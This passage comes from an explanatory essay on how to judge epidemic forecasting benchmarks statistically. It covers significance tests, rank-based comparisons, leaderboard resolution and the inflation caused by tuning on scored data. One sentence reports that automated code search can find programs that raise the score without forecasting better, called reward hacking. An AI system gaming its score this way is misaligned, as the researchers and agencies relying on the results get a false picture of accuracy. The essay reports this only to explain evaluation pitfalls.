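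The datasets are not independent studies either. Eight of the 11 main datasets cover the United States during the COVID-19 years, and two of those eight measure the same quantity, COVID-19 hospital admissions by state.

Wider intervals would probably not change the benchmark's main result. Across 12 datasets from the COVID-19 years, the spatial models' errors averaged 1.8 times those of persistence, a gap that is hard to explain by one or two unusual months. The finding that all but two methods did significantly worse than persistence during outbreaks is less certain, because their errors were at most 12% higher and each region had few outbreaks.

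### Testing two forecasters on the same dates

The usual test for comparing two forecasters is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each date, take the difference between the two forecasters' scores. If the average difference over n dates is d̄, the test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(σ² / n), with σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₖ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j steps apart. For forecasts k steps ahead, the sum stops at k − 1 because the errors of ideal forecasts k or more steps apart are unrelated. Values beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level.

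Suppose two models forecast four weeks ahead from 100 weekly origins. Their scores differ by 2 admissions on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. If we ignore the overlap, the statistic is 2.0, which is just significant. But if differences one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, σ² is four times as large and the statistic falls to 1.0.

The result also depends on the estimator of σ². Lerch and colleagues compared two common estimators and found that one tended to give larger variance estimates, and so weaker evidence, particularly in long series. In an epidemic, the dependence can also last far longer than k − 1 steps, since a model that handles a new variant badly may score worse than the other for months.

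The test can also fail to detect that a naive benchmark is less accurate than another model, because the benchmark's errors can be strongly correlated over time (*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, 2024). This could happen with a seasonal benchmark for flu, which would be wrong in the same direction for weeks if the season came early.

Bracher and colleagues note that the test has no widely accepted extension to several locations. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, an evaluation of the European COVID-19 hub, used no formal test because it was unclear how best to apply one across many models. A simple option is to average the score differences over all regions on each date and test the resulting single series. Regions that rise together then count as one observation per date.

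Economists have developed more general tests. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) proposes one test of whether two forecasters are equally accurate on average over all units and dates, and another of whether they are equally accurate in each of several groups of units. In simulations, the tests worked well even with little information on how the units depended on one another. The paper uses them to compare the economic growth forecasts of the OECD and the International Monetary Fund. A benchmark could use the second test to compare models in large and small states.

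The groups should not come from the results. If a researcher groups states by how well a model did and then tests each group, the tests will too often show a difference where none exists. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) shows how to correct for this when a clustering algorithm forms the groups.

A statistically significant difference between two sets of forecasts does not necessarily extend to the models that produced them. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) notes that researchers widely use the Diebold–Mariano test to compare models, although that was not its original purpose. The test can show that one set of stored forecasts was better than another, but the same model would have produced different forecasts with other settings or random starting weights.

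### Ranking 15 models on 40 datasets

A benchmark with many datasets can instead rank the models on each dataset and compare their average ranks. *EpiCastBench* does this with 15 models and 40 public datasets, each with 60 to 2,088 time steps and 4 to 107 series. Of these datasets, 21 cover COVID-19, 9 cover dengue, and the rest cover chikungunya, Zika, influenza, tuberculosis, measles and chickenpox.

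The models range from a naive forecast to neural networks and two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. The evaluation uses a fixed origin, default settings and a single random seed. The forecast horizons are 7, 14 and 30 days for daily data, 4, 8 and 12 weeks for weekly data, and 6, 12 and 24 months for monthly data. A model's rank on a daily dataset can therefore depend on a single week.

The researchers first used the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would allow. It gave p-values well below 0.01 for every horizon and error measure. This shows only that the 15 models are not all equally good. They then used a procedure called Multiple Comparisons with the Best to find which models were statistically indistinguishable from the top one. Hewamalage and colleagues describe it as practically equivalent to the Nemenyi test, in which two models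 differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical distance

CD = q √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

For k = 15 models and N = 40 datasets, the square root is exactly 1, so the critical distance equals q, which is about 3.39 ranks at the 5% level.

At the shortest horizon, Chronos-2 had an average rank of 2.04, TimesFM 2.43 and KAN, the best of the other models, 5.66. Chronos-2 was therefore 3.62 ranks ahead of KAN, slightly more than the critical distance. But the formula for that distance assumes 40 independent datasets. If the datasets were equivalent to only 35 independent ones, the critical distance would also be about 3.62, and the lead would no longer be significant.

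The 35 datasets may well provide less evidence than 35 independent ones would. The collection includes US influenza data twice, by state and by region. Four of the COVID-19 datasets, for the Czech Republic, Switzerland, Italy and Canada, end in the same month, May 2024. But many of the others end at different times, so their test periods cover different phases of the pandemic.

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that adding poor models can widen the critical distance until mediocre ones seem no worse than the best. With very many series, the distance shrinks and even tiny differences become significant.

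The naive forecast had the highest median error at every horizon, but this may not contradict SpatialEpiBench, because the forecast probably wasn't persistence, although the paper describes it that way. On the Czech COVID-19 data, its RMSE for the last week was 217 cases per region, while several models using the same recent data had errors of about 1. Repeating the previous day's count could hardly have missed by 217. The country's roughly 4.7 million confirmed cases average about 218 per region per day over the whole series, so the naive model seems to have forecast the long-run average.

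### What a leaderboard can resolve

Another weakness of average ranks is that they depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model A beats model B on two datasets and loses on the third. Their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so A leads. If we add two models that come last on the first two datasets but finish between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model's own results have changed.

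Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, replayed the history of four general forecasting leaderboards. Ranking rules of this kind reversed the order of 43 pairs of top-ten entries whose own results had not changed. Ranking by the geometric mean of each model's error relative to a fixed baseline can't cause such reversals.

Sikder and Pillutla also calculated each leaderboard's resolution, the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time. GIFT-Eval, a widely cited leaderboard for pretrained forecasting models, scores models on 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon, but these come from only 28 datasets, which they treated as the independent units. Its resolution was 6.8 rank places, while neighbouring models in the top ten were typically 0.91 places apart. Detecting a difference that small would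 take about 48 times as many datasets.

Their simulations also showed that an ordinary bootstrap is too lenient with 28 datasets, finding a false difference 6–10% of the time instead of 5%. The problem is far worse with three waves. In the worked example, the resolution is about 11 admissions, nearly four times the observed lead. If the true lead were 3 admissions and the waves varied as much as they do there, a benchmark would need 14 waves for an 80% chance of detecting it.

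### Choosing models on the data that score them

The intervals and tests above assume that researchers chose the models without looking at the scored data. Lyu and colleagues met this condition in SpatialEpiBench by tuning the models' settings on the first training window, before the first scored forecast. But with only one window, the choice of settings depends partly on chance. Resampling months doesn't capture this uncertainty, because every resample reuses forecasts made with the same settings.

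Klüttermann et al. (2026) found in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* that the choice of settings and the number of datasets affected rankings of anomaly detectors much more than the random seed or the error measure did. Adding datasets made the rankings more stable, but only up to a point. An epidemic benchmark could measure the effect of tuning by tuning each model on several early windows and reporting how much its later score varies.

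Seeds still matter when a model is trained only once, as in EpiCastBench. SpatialEpiBench instead trains a model more than 100 times per horizon on a 1,000-day series. If each fit starts from new random weights, and the seed typically changes one fit's error by 5%, the effect on the average error is about 0.5%. If runs differ by 2%, reporting the best of five seeds will make a model look about 2.3% better than it does in a typical run.

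Choosing the best variant on the scored data has the same effect, which is why Lyu and colleagues call their best-variant results an optimistic setting. How much this distorts a ranking depends on whether every model benefits equally. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared the same neural networks tuned on validation data and on the test set. Tuning on the test set always inflated accuracy, but in 35 of 40 network-benchmark pairs the inflation was smaller than the usual variation between runs. The rankings barely changed because all the networks gained by similar amounts.

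Comparing the best variant of each model in SpatialEpiBench favours the networks, because persistence and ARIMA have no variants to choose from. Many networks still lost to persistence.

Automated code search makes the problem worse because it tries so many candidates. If 250 equally good programs, roughly the number TusoAI tried, had validation errors that differed by chance with a standard deviation of 2%, the one with the lowest error would look 5–6% better than it is. The effect would be smaller in a real search because the candidates resemble one another.

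A search can also find programs that raise the score without forecasting better, which researchers call reward hacking. Martinson and colleagues report that optimising errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this in their experiments.

Aygün and colleagues found that 14 machine-written models beat CDC's ensemble, but their comparison covers only three forecast dates. Across four horizons and 52 states and territories, that makes 624 forecasts, all from the same few weeks.

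### Sealed periods and new seasons

One remedy is to hold out the last part of each series and score models on it once, after all choices are final. This removes the advantage of having tried many variants, but the held-out data adds only one wave or season, so it may not settle close comparisons. The rule is also hard to enforce with public data, because developers can look at the held-out period and pretrained models may have trained on it.

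*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) argues that a simple comparison of errors can help an agency choose a model, even without a formal test, if the forecasts were truly prospective and the researchers made no other comparisons. Forecasting a new season can meet the first condition, but entering ten models and reporting only the best would violate the second.

One good season is weak evidence of a model's skill. InfluPaint, a flu model that treats a season's data as an image and fills in the missing part, ranked 24th of 27 models by WIS in the 2023–24 FluSight season and 1st of 36 in 2024–25, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). Its developers improved the method between the two seasons, so we can't tell how much of the rise was luck. Even in 2024–25, it ranked 11th by relative WIS.

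For this reason, scores broken down by wave or season should come with the number of waves or seasons they cover. The influenza-like illness data in SpatialEpiBench run from 2010 to 2019, which leaves about seven scored seasons after the first training window. That is enough to identify a model that wins consistently, but the COVID-19 datasets that end in 2021 contain far fewer waves.

Waiting for 14 American winters is impractical, but data from other countries can fill in some of the missing seasons. Flu peaks in the middle of the year in Australia and Chile, so their seasons are partly independent of those in the United States. Adding them would distinguish similarly performing models better than splitting the same American winters into smaller regions.
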